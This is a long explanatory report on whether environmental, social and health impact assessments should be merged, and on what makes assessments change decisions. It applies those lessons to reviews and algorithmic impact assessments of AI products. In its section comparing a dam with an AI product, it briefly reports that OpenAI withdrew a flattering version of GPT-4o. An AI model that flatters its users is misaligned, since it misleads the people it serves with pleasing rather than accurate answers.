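|---|---|---|
| Broad assessments treat some subjects thinly | A 1993 study called social and economic effects the "poor relations" in British environmental statements, and a 2002 study found little improvement | Choose the right experts during scoping |
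| The environment needs its own advocate | A merged assessment weighs economic gains against environmental losses, and then the developer's application emphasises the same gains again | Agree on the assessment's goal at the outset |
| People disagree about what "sustainable" means | Teams tend to adopt a weak version, in which economic gains can make up for environmental losses | State the chosen meaning openly |
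| Experts end up making trade-offs that belong to elected politicians | In 2008 the UK gave an appointed commission power over major infrastructure, and after complaints it restored a role for elected politicians in 2011 | Experts may improve a design first, but politicians still decide whether to approve it |
| Experts from different fields do not understand one another | Canadian review panels hear from many specialists, but rarely get an analysis that combines their findings | This is a real difficulty, and remains unsolved |

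The reply about agreeing on a goal is the least convincing. People can agree that a road should be sustainable and still disagree about how much wetland a shorter journey is worth. If experts settle that question inside a merged assessment, the politicians who read it may not realise that the experts had to make a choice. The reply about expertise depends heavily on scoping, because nobody will analyse an issue that was left out at that stage.

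### Eight responses

The same journal published eight responses from 12 authors in nine countries. Retief, Bond and colleagues (2014) summarised them in *International perspectives on the strengthening of impact assessment through integration and focus*. The same five researchers had written the original article, so their summary is one side's account of the debate, though they concede a good deal to their critics.

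Several respondents defended the variety of names. Cashmore and Morgan pointed out that a separate name gives a type of assessment its own identity and boundary. Supporters of social impact assessment use the name to assert that social effects deserve attention apart from environmental ones. The variety also reflects local circumstances. Language impact assessment makes sense in Wales, where the native language is under threat, while indigenous impact assessment is more relevant in Australia. Retief and colleagues accepted that reducing this variety could be counterproductive. But they suspected that it arose more from politics and power than from any need to improve practice, and they questioned whether an assessment must be separate to deal with language well.

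Other respondents saw the law as an obstacle to merging. Canter and Ross were concerned that legislation increasingly specifies what an assessment must contain and what it can do, which may conflict with a broad study of sustainability. Sánchez added that fear of lawsuits can also discourage merging. An agency that volunteers a chapter on a subject the law doesn't mention may give its opponents more to challenge.

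Vanclay wanted social and environmental specialists to collaborate more but keep their own assessments, rather than integrate them further. Vanclay also noted that businesses had adopted social impact assessment voluntarily because they found it useful, whereas organisations may carry out a legally required assessment merely to comply. A merger could therefore make a study that managers chose to do part of one they do only to comply.

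Most of the responses dealt with practical problems and strongly supported greater integration, though they differed on how to achieve it. Cashmore and Morgan doubted that impact assessment was under any particular threat. All the respondents agreed that the field needed better evidence that its assessments work. The summary cites no comparison of merged and separate assessments, so the debate was mainly an exchange of professional opinion.

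### Does the environment lose out?

Sceptics had made a more specific prediction eight years earlier. In 2006, Morrison-Saunders and Fischer warned that merged assessments "may simply serve to promote dominant economic perspectives", as Bond and Morrison-Saunders (2009) recount in *Sustainability appraisal*. Every proposed development promises some economic or social gain, while the environment at best stays as it was and more often suffers a series of small losses. When an assessment adds up gains and losses of every kind, the environment therefore usually loses. Morrison-Saunders later led the 2014 call for integration, which included this argument among the five objections.

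Most of the evidence on this prediction comes from England. From 2004, EU law required member states to carry out strategic environmental assessments (SEAs), which assess plans and programmes as an EIA assesses a single project. In the same year, a new English planning act required councils to appraise the sustainability of their local plans, which set out where homes, businesses and roads should go. To avoid duplication, the government told councils how to meet both requirements in one process, so the environmental assessment became part of a sustainability appraisal that also covers social and economic effects.

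In a 2009 study, Thérivel and colleagues examined the appraisals of 45 of these plans. According to Bond and Morrison-Saunders, the appraisals predicted social and economic benefits but only mildly positive, or even negative, environmental effects. In *Advancing the theory and practice of impact assessment* (2013), Pope, Bond and colleagues concluded that the study confirmed the sceptics' concern.

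That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The study found that the environment did worst in the plans, but a plan to build thousands of homes would probably harm the environment whoever assessed it. A separate environmental assessment might have predicted the same harm and been no better at preventing it. The planning officers blamed the government, saying its emphasis on targets for housing and jobs "skews the planning process".

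Bond and Morrison-Saunders also describe how an appraisal can make a plan look better than it is. Suppose a council plans 10,000 new homes. If the appraisal measures the energy efficiency of each home, the plan scores well, because new homes waste less heat than old ones. If it measures total greenhouse gas emissions, the plan scores badly, because 10,000 more homes will emit more gas however efficient they are. The council also chooses which alternatives to compare. Building on an old industrial site may be better than building on farmland but still not be sustainable, and the comparison may leave out the option of building fewer homes.

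These weaknesses are in the choice of measures and alternatives, so they could also affect an assessment that covered only the environment. A merged appraisal is more prone to them because "sustainable" has many meanings and the people who write the plan are also responsible for appraising it.

### How much integration is too much?

Tajima and Fischer provided a more direct test in 2013. English councils were applying up to eight kinds of assessment to their plans, including health and equality assessments, and had tied some more closely than others to the sustainability appraisal. *Should different impact assessment instruments be integrated?* examined how each assessment's influence on decisions varied with how closely its process, results and staff were integrated. Some integration helped, but too much, particularly in the process, seemed to reduce each assessment's influence, because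 the appraisal was meant to balance all concerns against one another.

For example, health specialists writing a separate assessment might warn councillors that traffic fumes would harm people living on a proposed site beside a motorway. In a sustainability appraisal, the same warning would appear alongside jobs and affordable housing, and the site might still be rated well overall. The specialists would still have identified the problem, but they would have less influence on the decision, much as a combined score can hide one severe risk.

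Fischer, in *Linking SEA with other assessment and planning tools*, describes the relationship between integration and effectiveness as a parabola. Assessments done in isolation achieved little, linked assessments achieved the most, and fully integrated ones achieved less again. This is the best evidence that coordination can work better than either separation or a full merger, but it is only a correlation. Councils may have fully merged the assessments they cared about least, which would have had little influence anyway.

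Fischer also contrasts two Dutch procedures. The "e-test" of proposed laws was informal, flexible and covered several kinds of effect. Decision-makers liked it, but it seldom led to any change. They disliked the separate, formal EIA because it took time and money, but it was rather effective at changing decisions. This is a good reason not to judge a merged process by how much its users like it. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of merging, since the e-test applied to legislation and EIA mostly applies to projects. EIA's formal requirements may also have mattered more than its narrower scope.

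Complete separation also causes problems. Fischer and colleagues found that in German local government, where departments work largely independently, individual assessments were often thorough and of high quality, but their results were not always consistent. Officials sometimes ignored useful data from another department's assessment because they considered it that department's responsibility. Supporters of merging complain about this same duplication and isolation, but sharing data would address much of it without a merged conclusion.

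Fischer's advice depends on how power is distributed among the participants. If they are open to different solutions, they can produce a single assessment through discussion, as participants did for a waste management strategy in Vienna. If some are much more powerful than others, as in transport planning, they can steer the discussion, and outsiders may not be able to tell how the group reached its result. In that case, Fischer would keep the assessments separate and coordinate them. He acknowledges that there is not yet enough evidence for clear recommendations. He also co-wrote the 2006 warning and the English and German studies, so much of the evidence for his position comes from him and his colleagues.

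### What the merged appraisals changed

*Effectiveness of English local plan SA/SEAs* (2019) cites surveys in which the share of English plans changed in response to appraisals rose from about 50% in 1995 to 70% in 2002 and 70–80% by 2008. The merged process became compulsory in 2004, so it evidently did not stop appraisals from having some effect. But the figures cannot show whether merging helped, because most of the increase came before 2004 and the new law also required better evidence, a comparison of alternatives and monitoring.

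Most of the changes were small. The 2019 study examined the appraisals of 15 recently adopted local plans. It also drew on interviews with four consultants and one planner, who between them had worked on nine of the appraisals, and on questionnaires from 11 planners elsewhere. The results on mitigation were as follows:

| Mitigation in the 15 appraisals | Number |
|---|---|
| Detailed proposals | 7 |
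| Some proposals | 5 |
| Only a reference to policies already in the plan | 1 |
| None found | 2 |

Only three appraisals made clear whether the council had adopted the proposed mitigation. Another four recorded that planners had taken it into account but did not explain how. All the proposed measures were minor changes of wording. In Derbyshire Dales, for instance, the appraisal recommended stronger protection for historic sites, and officers amended one line of a policy. The appraisals seem to have been more useful for choosing building sites, since many explained clearly how the council had narrowed a long list to a short one, but it is hard to tell whether they influenced those choices or only recorded them.

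Scotland kept its environmental assessment separate, so it offers a comparison. In *SEA in Scotland, SA in England → Sustainability?*, Hayes (2012) traces this decision to a royal commission's conclusion that adding social and economic effects could marginalise the environment. Scotland's 2005 act therefore does not require those effects to be assessed. Hayes studied two plans in Scotland and two in England, in each case one covering a single council's area and one covering several. In *Re-examining the Rationale for Strategic Assessment*, Hayes, Barker and Jones describe the cases and draw on 32 interviews, mostly with the people involved.

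| | England | Scotland |
|---|---|---|
| Plans studied | Black Country and Tunbridge Wells | TAYplan and Falkirk |
| Subject of the assessment | Environmental, social and economic effects | Environmental effects |
| Who carried it out | Consultants | The authorities' own staff |
| Political support | Little active interest | Strong |
| Main influence on the plans | Marginal changes to wording | Marginal changes to wording |

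The last row comes from Hayes (2013). *Strategic Assessment in England and Scotland* found that assessments mostly led planners to strengthen or clarify policies, refer to other plans or require further assessments later. Some interviewees thought their plans would have turned out the same without an assessment. Others pointed out that national policy and earlier commitments had left little room for change.

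Four cases are too few to rule out a modest difference between the two systems, and Hayes did not count the changes in each. But Scotland's assessments also had little influence, even though political support and in-house staff should have given them an advantage. Merging is therefore unlikely to be the main reason English appraisals have so little influence.

Fear of breaking the law affected assessments in both countries. A Falkirk interviewee told Hayes and colleagues that the risk of a legal challenge discouraged staff from writing the shorter, more focused assessments the government said it wanted. In the Black Country, one interviewee thought the purpose of the appraisal was "literally to tick the box".

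More recent judgements slightly favour Scotland. In *Strategic Impact Assessment*, a journal issue edited by Askham and Fothergill (2022), Fischer rated how well the UK's assessments change plans as "low to moderate". He rated their ability to avoid trade-offs as low, because the economy tends to take priority over the natural environment. He thought the quality of Scottish assessments was becoming "particularly commendable", and gave Scotland a higher score for its legislation, guidance and expertise. These ratings are one expert's reading of the research and do not establish that Scottish plans do less harm.

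### One assessment for every policy

Since 2003 the European Commission has used an integrated assessment of its policy proposals instead of several separate ones. The department that develops a proposal also assesses it, and the Commission's Secretariat-General oversees the system. Pope and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Franz and Kirkpatrick, which found that many departments concentrated on economic issues and gave less attention to environmental and social ones.

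The sceptics predicted this, but merging was only one possible cause. The Commission designed the system partly to promote sustainable development and partly to reduce bureaucracy and speed up development, and the second aim favours economic effects. A department that assesses its own proposal also has little reason to look for harms outside its field. Either separate specialists or a merged team independent of the department might have corrected this bias.

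The UK had similar trouble with regulatory impact assessments, which are officials' studies of a proposed policy's likely effects. *The politics of sustainable development in UK government* found that they were "far from integrated". Many covered a narrow range of effects, came late in the process or consulted few outsiders, and they did not explicitly show how officials had made trade-offs. Merging assessments on paper therefore does not guarantee an integrated analysis.

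### Health inside environmental assessments

Critics argue that environmental assessments cover health poorly. Morrison-Saunders and colleagues cite several works that say so, including a 1998 book by the British Medical Association, and others with similar complaints about wildlife and cultural heritage. They suggest that such complaints are common because a specialist can easily find gaps in a chapter that has to be brief. A brief chapter may still contain everything the decision requires, so its length is weak evidence of neglect.

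A separate health impact assessment can go into more depth than one merged with other assessments, but it may have less influence. Pope and colleagues say health impact assessment has accepted methods but perhaps less recognition and institutional support than some other kinds. Fischer reports that Vanclay saw this as a reason to link assessments, because a voluntary study becomes more visible if it accompanies one that the law requires. Health specialists may therefore have to choose between writing a short chapter that officials must consider and a full study that officials can ignore.

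Linking the health and environmental assessments would avoid that choice. The health specialists could write their own study, and the environmental statement could report its conclusions. These arguments about health remain professional opinion, because none includes a count of the decisions that either arrangement changed.

### Cuts and deadlines

Governments have also been reducing impact assessment in ways that have nothing to do with merging. The five researchers behind the 2014 debate examined this "streamlining" in a separate article that year, with Bond as lead author. Morrison-Saunders and colleagues repeat its main examples:

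- Canada restricted which projects needed an assessment.
- South Africa limited the time for public participation.
- England removed opportunities for the public to take part in sustainability appraisals.
- Western Australia ended the right to appeal against a decision about how much assessment a project needed.

They object that these reforms aim at efficiency as developers see it and neglect how well assessment protects the environment. None of the four reforms combines different specialisms. But a government can describe both a merger and a cut as streamlining, and if it makes both at once, either could be the cause of a later fall in quality.

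The timing of England's reforms shows that the public lost the chance to comment early because of a push for speed rather than the merger. In mid-2008, four years after the merged process became compulsory, the government changed the procedure to produce plans faster. From then on, councils had to consult only three official bodies about what an appraisal should cover, and the public could not comment until the appraisal of the draft plan.

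The largest budget cuts came after 2010, when the government reduced funding for councils' planning departments by almost 53% in real terms, according to *Effectiveness of English local plan SA/SEAs*. Researchers had already found by then that appraisals mostly fine-tuned plans, so the cuts did not create that pattern. The 2019 study found no clear sign that the cuts had made appraisals less effective, but it warned that this might not last, and its sample of 15 plans could easily have missed a moderate decline. Earlier research gives more reason for concern, because plans changed more when staff had spent more days on the appraisal. Councils that put more resources into appraisals may already have been more willing to change their plans, but the finding suggests that merging assessments to save specialists' time could also reduce their influence.

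England's experience also counts against the claim that merging protects assessment from cuts. England had a single sustainability appraisal for local plans, much as supporters of integration recommend. But in 2016 an expert group advising the government called it one of the most time-consuming parts of writing a plan, and proposed applying it to fewer plans and giving less attention to alternatives. By 2022 the government had indicated that it might abolish the appraisal.

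Scotland kept its environmental assessment separate and extended it to government policies and proposed laws. In Askham and Fothergill's collection, Cara Davidson, the Scottish Government's head of strategic environmental assessment, describes the in-house team that carries out many of these assessments and the office that coordinates official correspondence about them. Political support probably explains more of this difference than the form of the assessment does. Scotland has since begun to combine assessments too, publishing an integrated one for its draft national planning framework.

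## Why do some assessments change decisions, and does this hold for AI?

England's merged assessments and Scotland's separate ones had similarly modest effects, so something other than merging probably explains why some assessments change much more. Researchers have proposed four conditions:

- The assessment starts before the developer has fixed the design.
- Specialists in the subject work inside the organisation that makes the decision.
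- Outsiders can see the assessment and challenge it.
- Someone can enforce the duty to do it properly.

Most of the evidence comes from case studies of a few organisations. It shows how each condition can matter, but not how much difference each one usually makes.

### An early start

Cashmore and colleagues argued that environmental impact assessments had modest influence mainly because they were separate from the decisions they were supposed to inform. Assessments often became stand-alone reports that officials could read without basing their decisions on them.

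Ortolano and Shepherd (1995), in *Environmental Impact Assessment*, explain why developers start assessments late. An assessment costs money, so a developer has little reason to begin one until the project is well defined and likely to get funding and approval. By then the developer has usually settled the project's type, size and location, so the assessors can only suggest ways to reduce the damage.

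In the late 1970s, the environmental unit of the Canadian power company Hydro-Québec wrote impact statements for projects that other staff had already planned. The company then met strong resistance to its very large hydroelectric schemes. By the early 1990s it was assessing projects while it planned them and had a vice-presidency for the environment. It also gave opponents a part in some decisions, so earlier assessment was only one of several changes.

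### Specialists on the inside

The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds federal dams and flood defences, created environmental units in more than 35 of its offices during the 1970s and hired several hundred environmental professionals, many of them to write impact statements. According to Ortolano and Shepherd, some learned to influence the engineers and used office politics to alter or stop damaging proposals.

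Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* suggests why the people an agency hires to assess impacts can matter more than the report they write. An agency that must study a dam's effects on fish has to employ fisheries scientists, who probably care more about fish than civil engineers do. These scientists can bring up fish in meetings long before anyone drafts an impact statement.

Serge Taylor studied the Corps and the Forest Service in *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984). *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) summarises his findings that an environmental unit's effectiveness depended on its commitment, its autonomy, its outside support and the clarity of its goals. Expertise was therefore not enough. If managers can safely ignore a biologist's advice, the biologist needs allies who can create consequences for ignoring it.

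### Pressure from outside

NEPA did not specify who would enforce it, and many federal agencies resisted it at first. In 1970 an executive order gave the Council on Environmental Quality more power to oversee the agencies, and the council then issued three increasingly detailed sets of guidelines. Judges also began to halt projects with inadequate impact statements. Bamberger and Mulligan report that agency employees credit this oversight with making environmental concerns part of their agencies' normal work.

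Ortolano and Shepherd use the term "control mechanism" for anything that makes developers take assessment seriously, such as an environmental agency's power to block a project. Australia's national government lacked one between 1975 and 1985. The minister who proposed a project decided whether it needed an impact statement, and citizens could not sue unless the project directly harmed them. Ministers called for fewer than ten statements a year, covering only 4% of the proposals considered significant.

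Public criticism can also change a project. Assessors of a proposed dam on Taiwan's Liwu River used a numerical rating to value the scenery it would destroy, and opponents ridiculed them for it. After a second, independent assessment, Taiwan halted the dam and made the area a national park. But analysts had also re-examined the dam's economics, and their findings may have mattered as much as the scenery.

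Outside pressure alone does not make developers start assessing risks early. A developer who fears a lawsuit may just write a more thorough report about a design it has already chosen.

### Two radio chips under one privacy law

Bamberger and Mulligan offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison, and they study technology instead of construction. In 2002 Congress, drawing roughly on NEPA's impact statement, required federal agencies to write a privacy impact assessment (PIA) before developing or buying a computer system that handles personal information. The White House budget office told agencies to identify threats to privacy, discuss alternatives, and state which design choices they had made because of the PIA.

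Two departments then planned to put similar radio chips, which a device can read without touching them, into travel documents.

| | e-Passport | US-VISIT |
|---|---|---|
| Department | State | Homeland Security |
| Document | US passports | A form that foreign visitors carry |
| Data on the chip | The holder's details and photograph | A reference number only |
| Length of the PIA | About 2 pages | Two PIAs, of 8 and 33 pages |
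| Contents | No mention of the radio chip, its risks or any alternative | Data flows, access controls, threats and the defences against them |
| Official in charge of privacy | An assistant secretary with other duties | A chief privacy officer who reported to the head of the department |
| Result | Major protections added after public criticism, and a launch one year late | Concerns from outside groups reflected in later PIAs and the design. The department dropped the chips in 2007 |

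State Department staff were discussing "skimming", in which a stranger secretly reads the chip, as early as January 2003. The department did not order tests for it until February 2005, several months after finishing the PIA. In its proposed rule, the department dismissed encryption on the grounds that the chip held only what was already printed in the passport. But a stranger might be able to read an unprotected chip while the passport was closed inside a traveller's bag, and learn that the owner was American.

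Both programmes changed, so a poor assessment did not prevent improvements. After the criticism, the State Department added shielding to the passport's cover, a code that locks the chip, and encryption. But it never properly considered whether passports needed a radio chip at all. Similarly, when an EIA starts late, the developer adds mitigation to a project it has already chosen.

Two of the three explanations Bamberger and Mulligan give for the better process at Homeland Security are the independence of its chief privacy officer and the expertise of her staff. The officer, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, belonged to the department's senior leadership and stopped both the department and the White House from editing PIAs. She hired lawyers, technologists and others with experience of privacy work, and placed privacy officers inside operating units, including US-VISIT.

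The remaining explanation is an advisory committee of outside experts, which Kelly helped create. It set its own agenda and questioned officials from across the department. Bamberger and Mulligan cite psychological research suggesting that people consider objections more carefully when they must justify themselves to an audience whose views they do not know in advance.

The evidence is weakest for the committee's role. Both PIAs date from 2004, and the department did not announce the committee's first members until February 2005, so the committee could have affected only later work on the programme. The other two explanations are more plausible, but Homeland Security was also a new department, where Kelly had fewer settled habits to overcome. Some of the account comes from an interview with Kelly, who had an interest in the result.

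The contrast extended beyond these two programmes. The digital rights group CDT (2008) told a Senate committee that most State Department PIAs were one or two pages long, while those at some other agencies, such as Homeland Security, were 25 to 35 pages. Length is a crude measure, but two pages leave little room to discuss alternatives and risks, as the budget office wanted agencies to do.

Homeland Security's success also depended heavily on one person. After Kelly resigned, the post stood empty for ten months, and a new secretary moved authority over privacy to a central policy office. In 2006, according to agencies' own reports, the department had no complete and current PIA for 76% of the systems that needed one, compared with 16% across the government. These reports were not very reliable. The State Department, for example, claimed to have PIAs for 151% of its systems.

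The end of the US-VISIT chips is weak evidence that the PIAs stopped a deployment. The department dropped the chips because they could not establish that the person leaving the country was the one who had entered. Bamberger and Mulligan believe the PIA process helped expose such problems, but the chips might have failed their tests without it.

The PIA law also lacked the outside pressure that had strengthened NEPA. It gave the public no chance to comment on a draft, and by 2008 nobody had challenged a PIA in court. The privacy group EPIC (2024) was still urging the budget office to make sure agencies complied with the existing requirements.

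### A dam and an AI product

An AI company's review is more like a PIA than a study of a dam. The table compares a large dam with an AI product such as the retailer's refund agent.

| | Dam | AI product |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reviews | Few full assessments, as in Australia's fewer than ten a year | Many. Meta reviews an average of 1,800 items a month |
| Speed | Years. US impact statements averaged 4.5 years from 2010 to 2017 | Often immediate for a routine product at Meta, longer for a novel one |
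| Change after approval | Possible until construction, then expensive | Possible at any time, through a new model, new instructions or wider permissions |
| Public record | In the US, a draft, public comments and a final statement | Usually internal, though Canada's federal government publishes results |
| Court challenge | In the US, opponents can sue over an inadequate statement | Harder, because outsiders seldom see the assessment |
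| Who writes it | The developer, its consultants or a government agency | The company, and sometimes the product team itself |

The difference in numbers is smaller than it looks, because US agencies also exclude the great majority of their actions from detailed review. Microsoft's Sensitive Uses review, which handled more than 450 cases in a year, may be the closest equivalent to an impact statement. Even so, no company could hold a 45-day public consultation on every product update.

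One way to handle a large number of projects is to assess them as a group. Ortolano and Shepherd describe how China assessed entire industrial zones, so that a factory that moved into one needed very little further assessment. An AI company could similarly carry out an in-depth assessment of a shared platform for building agents, then check only what each new agent adds. The retailer's agent would still need its own review if it could do something the platform's assessors had not considered, such as paying refunds.

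Engineers have criticised EIA for examining a project at a single moment, although its design keeps changing, and an AI product can change even more often. But a company can first release an agent to a few customers and watch what happens, which isn't possible with a dam. It can also withdraw the agent, as OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o.

AI reviewers therefore get a second chance to influence the product, with better evidence. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (2021) explains that assessors must rely on earlier uses, tests and development records before release, but can study the system's real effects afterwards. Some harms are permanent, however. If an agent leaks customers' addresses, the retailer can switch it off but cannot make the addresses private again.

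In both fields, the organisation that wants the project often writes the assessment, as the last row of the table shows. The fields differ in how easily anyone else can check it.

### How company incentives shape the assessment

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a study of the likely effects of an automated system that makes or supports decisions. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues proposed AIAs for public agencies in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Report* (2018) and likened them to environmental assessments. They wanted affected communities to help determine where, or whether, an agency should use such a system.

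Selbst, in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), considers what would happen if the law required private companies to produce these assessments. The purposes would be to make developers consider harms early and to create a record from which regulators and the public can learn. Selbst expects early consideration to improve designs only at companies that feel a social obligation beyond complying with the law, but the record could be valuable whatever a company's motives.

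The pessimism about design comes from research on other laws. A company interpreting a vague legal duty tends to think about cost, reputation and the risk of lawsuits. It appoints officers and writes checklists, and judges may later accept these as proof of compliance even if little has improved. Selbst cites a study that found companies took data security more seriously than consumer privacy because security had a clearer effect on profit. The retailer similarly has more incentive to study refunds its agent pays by mistake than refunds the agent wrongly refuses, because customers bear the loss from wrongful refusals.

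Publishing AIAs would not fully solve this. A company that expects competitors and critics to read its assessment may write a vaguer one. If only a regulator reads it, the company may be more candid, but the public cannot tell whether the regulator has become too friendly with the industry. Selbst suggests that regulators could publish general lessons from confidential assessments. Regulators could also set clear minimum outcomes, which companies would find harder to reinterpret than a duty to consider harm.

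Some companies do more than the law requires. A study of American trucking suggested that large firms with well-known names were more likely to exceed environmental requirements. Committed employees can also push a company to do more, and competitors may then copy that company. Selbst's argument is therefore a prediction about how most companies would behave, and the evidence for it comes mainly from employment, privacy and environmental law, not from AIAs.

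The format of the questions also matters, and Selbst criticises Canada's questionnaire for its fixed answers. A department could tick "yes" to say that its system uses personal information without explaining why it needs the information or whether using it makes the results less fair. Selbst would ask developers to describe their data, explain why they chose it and say what effects they expect. Investigators could then use these answers if the system failed in a way that nobody had foreseen.

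### Recorded impacts and real harms

A company could complete an AIA honestly and still miss how its system harms people. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes an impact, which assessors define and measure, from the harm it stands for. For example, an EIA may record the level of a pollutant in a river, when the harm is that people downstream fall ill. For the refund agent, a 2% rate of wrongful refusals is an impact, and the harm might be that a customer cannot pay a bill that week.

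Assessments often have to measure a proxy for the harm, but a bad proxy can mislead everyone who relies on it. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania used software to help staff decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. The software predicted whether someone would report the child again and whether officials would place the child in foster care, neither of which is itself abuse. If officials had been more suspicious of some families than others, the software would tend to repeat that pattern, and could score well for accuracy by doing so.

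Metcalf and colleagues' starkest case is Facebook's human rights assessment of its role in Myanmar, which the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility carried out in 2018. Critics accused Facebook of helping to spread hatred in a conflict that drove 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh. The consultants recorded effects on rights such as security, privacy and freedom of expression, but did not mention the refugee crisis.

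Facebook also commissioned the assessment and decided how to respond to it. Metcalf and colleagues argue that accountability requires a separate body that can judge an assessment and demand changes. They would also involve people affected by the system, who may know of harms that engineers cannot measure. The retailer could ask customers who lost a refund how the loss affected them, and use their answers to decide what to count.

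The gap between impacts and harms is not unique to AI, since environmental impact assessments can have it too. But a river authority can draw on decades of research into how a pollutant affects health. Reviewers of a new kind of AI agent may have no comparable research linking its test scores to harm to its users.

### Has an AIA changed or stopped a deployment?

In Canada's published assessments, departments describe their AI systems but don't report what they changed because of the questionnaire. These assessments should otherwise be the best place to find out whether assessment changes decisions about AI. Metcalf and colleagues discuss the questionnaire but don't cite a system that a department changed or abandoned because of it.

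There are also doubts about how often departments complete the questionnaire when they should, according to Selbst, who cites a 2021 newspaper report in which Canada's privacy commissioner said the defence department had skirted the federal rules on AI. Metcalf and colleagues cite other Canadian critics who consider a scored list of yes-or-no questions a shallow form of accountability because departments do not have to explain how their systems work.

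Metcalf and colleagues credit the Myanmar assessment, together with public pressure, for Facebook's removal of accounts linked to the country's military. But the consultants' assessment report praises Facebook for having already removed military officials, so at least some of the removals came before the report.

The best evidence that assessments change decisions comes from outsiders who tested products already on sale. In the Gender Shades project, Joy Buolamwini and colleagues showed that several companies' facial analysis software made the most errors on the faces of darker-skinned women. A follow-up a year later found significantly less bias in those products than in similar ones the first study had left out. This comparison group makes the result stronger than most of the evidence on EIA. But the result covers only a few companies and a narrow fault that they could measure and correct.

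Gender Shades was an audit rather than an algorithmic impact assessment, because the researchers worked after the products were released and without access to the companies' internal designs. They could not order changes, so their influence came from publishing embarrassing results that others could check. Metcalf and colleagues think such audits cannot replace an assessment from inside the company, because outsiders usually cannot see how a product works.

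The reviews at Microsoft and OpenAI described earlier provide weaker evidence, because neither company has shown what it would have released without them.

### What carries over from environmental assessment

The findings about early starts and internal specialists carry over best to AI, because they concern how people behave in organisations and depend little on what the organisation builds. The two radio chip cases are some evidence that they apply to technology. The retailer should therefore bring in its reviewers while the product team is still deciding whether an agent needs to pay refunds, and let them report to someone other than the head of product. These two aims conflict to some extent, as Bamberger and Mulligan acknowledge, since a specialist who works with the product team every day may find it harder to stay independent of it.

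The lessons about outside challenge and enforcement partly apply to AI. Both fields need someone who can reject a poor assessment, but lawsuits and public comment are too slow for most AI releases. A company could publish assessments only for its riskiest systems and let a regulator or outside assessor inspect a sample of the rest. Mitigations also need checking in both fields, but for AI the checks must be repeated. An inspector needs to confirm only once that a road has its wildlife tunnels, while the retailer must check its £50 refund limit again whenever it changes the agent.

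The figures from studies of EIA do not apply to AI. Those studies found changes in about half to two-thirds of projects, but the projects were large, had already passed an initial screening and often faced public opposition, none of which is true of a typical product update. The finding that assessments rarely reverse a decision may not apply either. Cancelling a dam can waste years of planning, whereas the retailer could hold back its agent for a week with little disruption. AI reviewers might therefore find it easier to get a release stopped, though they might have only an afternoon to find a reason to stop it.

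## How well can a first sort pick out the risky systems?

A company that reviews thousands of AI products a year can't have four specialists spend an afternoon on each one, so it uses triage to choose which need a closer look. If the reviews are separate, the security form may still flag a refund agent that the privacy form wrongly cleared. With a single shared form, one mistake can keep the agent from reaching any specialist.

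### What a sort saves and what it misses

Suppose a company plans 1,000 releases, 20 of which have a serious problem. Its first sort correctly flags 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 20% of the other 980.

| | Serious problem | No serious problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to specialists | 18 | 196 | 214 |
| Released without a specialist | 2 | 784 | 786 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The specialists have 214 cases instead of 1,000, so they can spend about 4.7 times as long on each. The sort is worthwhile if this extra time improves detection enough to make up for the two problems the sort misses. Suppose a quick look at all 1,000 releases would find 10 of the 20 serious problems. To do better with the sort, the specialists would need to find more than 10 of the 18 problems that reach them, or about 56%. If the sort's sensitivity were only 60%, 12 problems would reach them, and they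 would need to find more than 83%.

The company could also audit a random 10% of the unflagged releases, or 79 cases. The audit would have about a 19% chance of including at least one of the two missed problems (1 − 0.9²). A 50% chance would require auditing about 230 cases, which is more than the sort sends to specialists. A random audit is more useful for measuring the sort's performance over time. After twelve batches like this one, the sort would have missed 24 problems, and a 10% audit would have a 92% chance of including at least one, though the auditors would still have to recognise it.

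### Four ways to sort

| Method | How it would handle the refund agent | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-completed questionnaire | The product team's answers determine the result | Cheap, and the team knows the product | The team may misread a question or play down a risk |
| Fixed triggers | Any agent that can pay out money goes to a specialist | Fast and easy to check | Misses risks that nobody wrote a trigger for |
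| Human panel | Several specialists discuss a short description | Can notice something unfamiliar | Uses up specialists' time |
| AI model | The model reads the design documents and rates the risk | Can read far more than a panel | May make the same mistake in every similar case |

Companies often combine these methods, as Microsoft and Meta do when software acts on a product team's answers.

### Questionnaires

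Companies have to work out how the EU AI Act classifies their own systems, so the Act offers a way to study questionnaires. For *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) turned the Act's rules into an online questionnaire and tried it on 78 employees of a large industrial company. Eleven used it while researchers watched, and 67 used it alone.

Twenty-one of the 67 had difficulty with particular questions. Nine mentioned the one about whether another EU law requires an outside body to check the product, which is hard to answer without knowing that law. Wording also caused mistakes. When the form asked whether a system was intended for a prohibited practice, several of the observed employees thought about how someone might misuse it, and often misclassified it as a result. That mistake makes a system seem riskier than it is, while confusion over a term such as "safety component"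 could make it seem either riskier or safer. Schnitzer and colleagues did not measure how many employees reached the right answer, so their study gives no error rate.

Employees also struggled to classify systems that were still in development. Reviewers have the most influence before a team settles the design, but that is also when the team knows least about what the system will do. The retailer may need to sort the refund agent once as an idea and again before release.

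A team can understand every question and still rate its own risks too low. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, blame optimism, first estimates that influence later ones, and the delays that a high rating can cause. They would replace estimates of likelihood and impact with 64 checkable factors. The form would ask whether anyone has tested the refund agent for bias, how diverse the customers are and how often bias incidents have happened, instead of how likely the agent is to treat customers unfairly.

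The proposal draws on general research into judgement, and answers to factual questions do seem harder to skew than guesses about likelihood. But Murphy and Matthews add the factors into a score, which could hide one alarming answer among many mild ones. A company could instead let any one alarming answer trigger a closer assessment.

### Fixed triggers

The closest evidence on sorting by fixed categories comes from NEPA, whose categorical exclusions spare routine projects from detailed review. In 2005 Congress created five new exclusions for oil and gas work on federal land. The Bureau of Land Management used them to approve about 6,100 of 22,000 drilling applications from 2006 to 2008.

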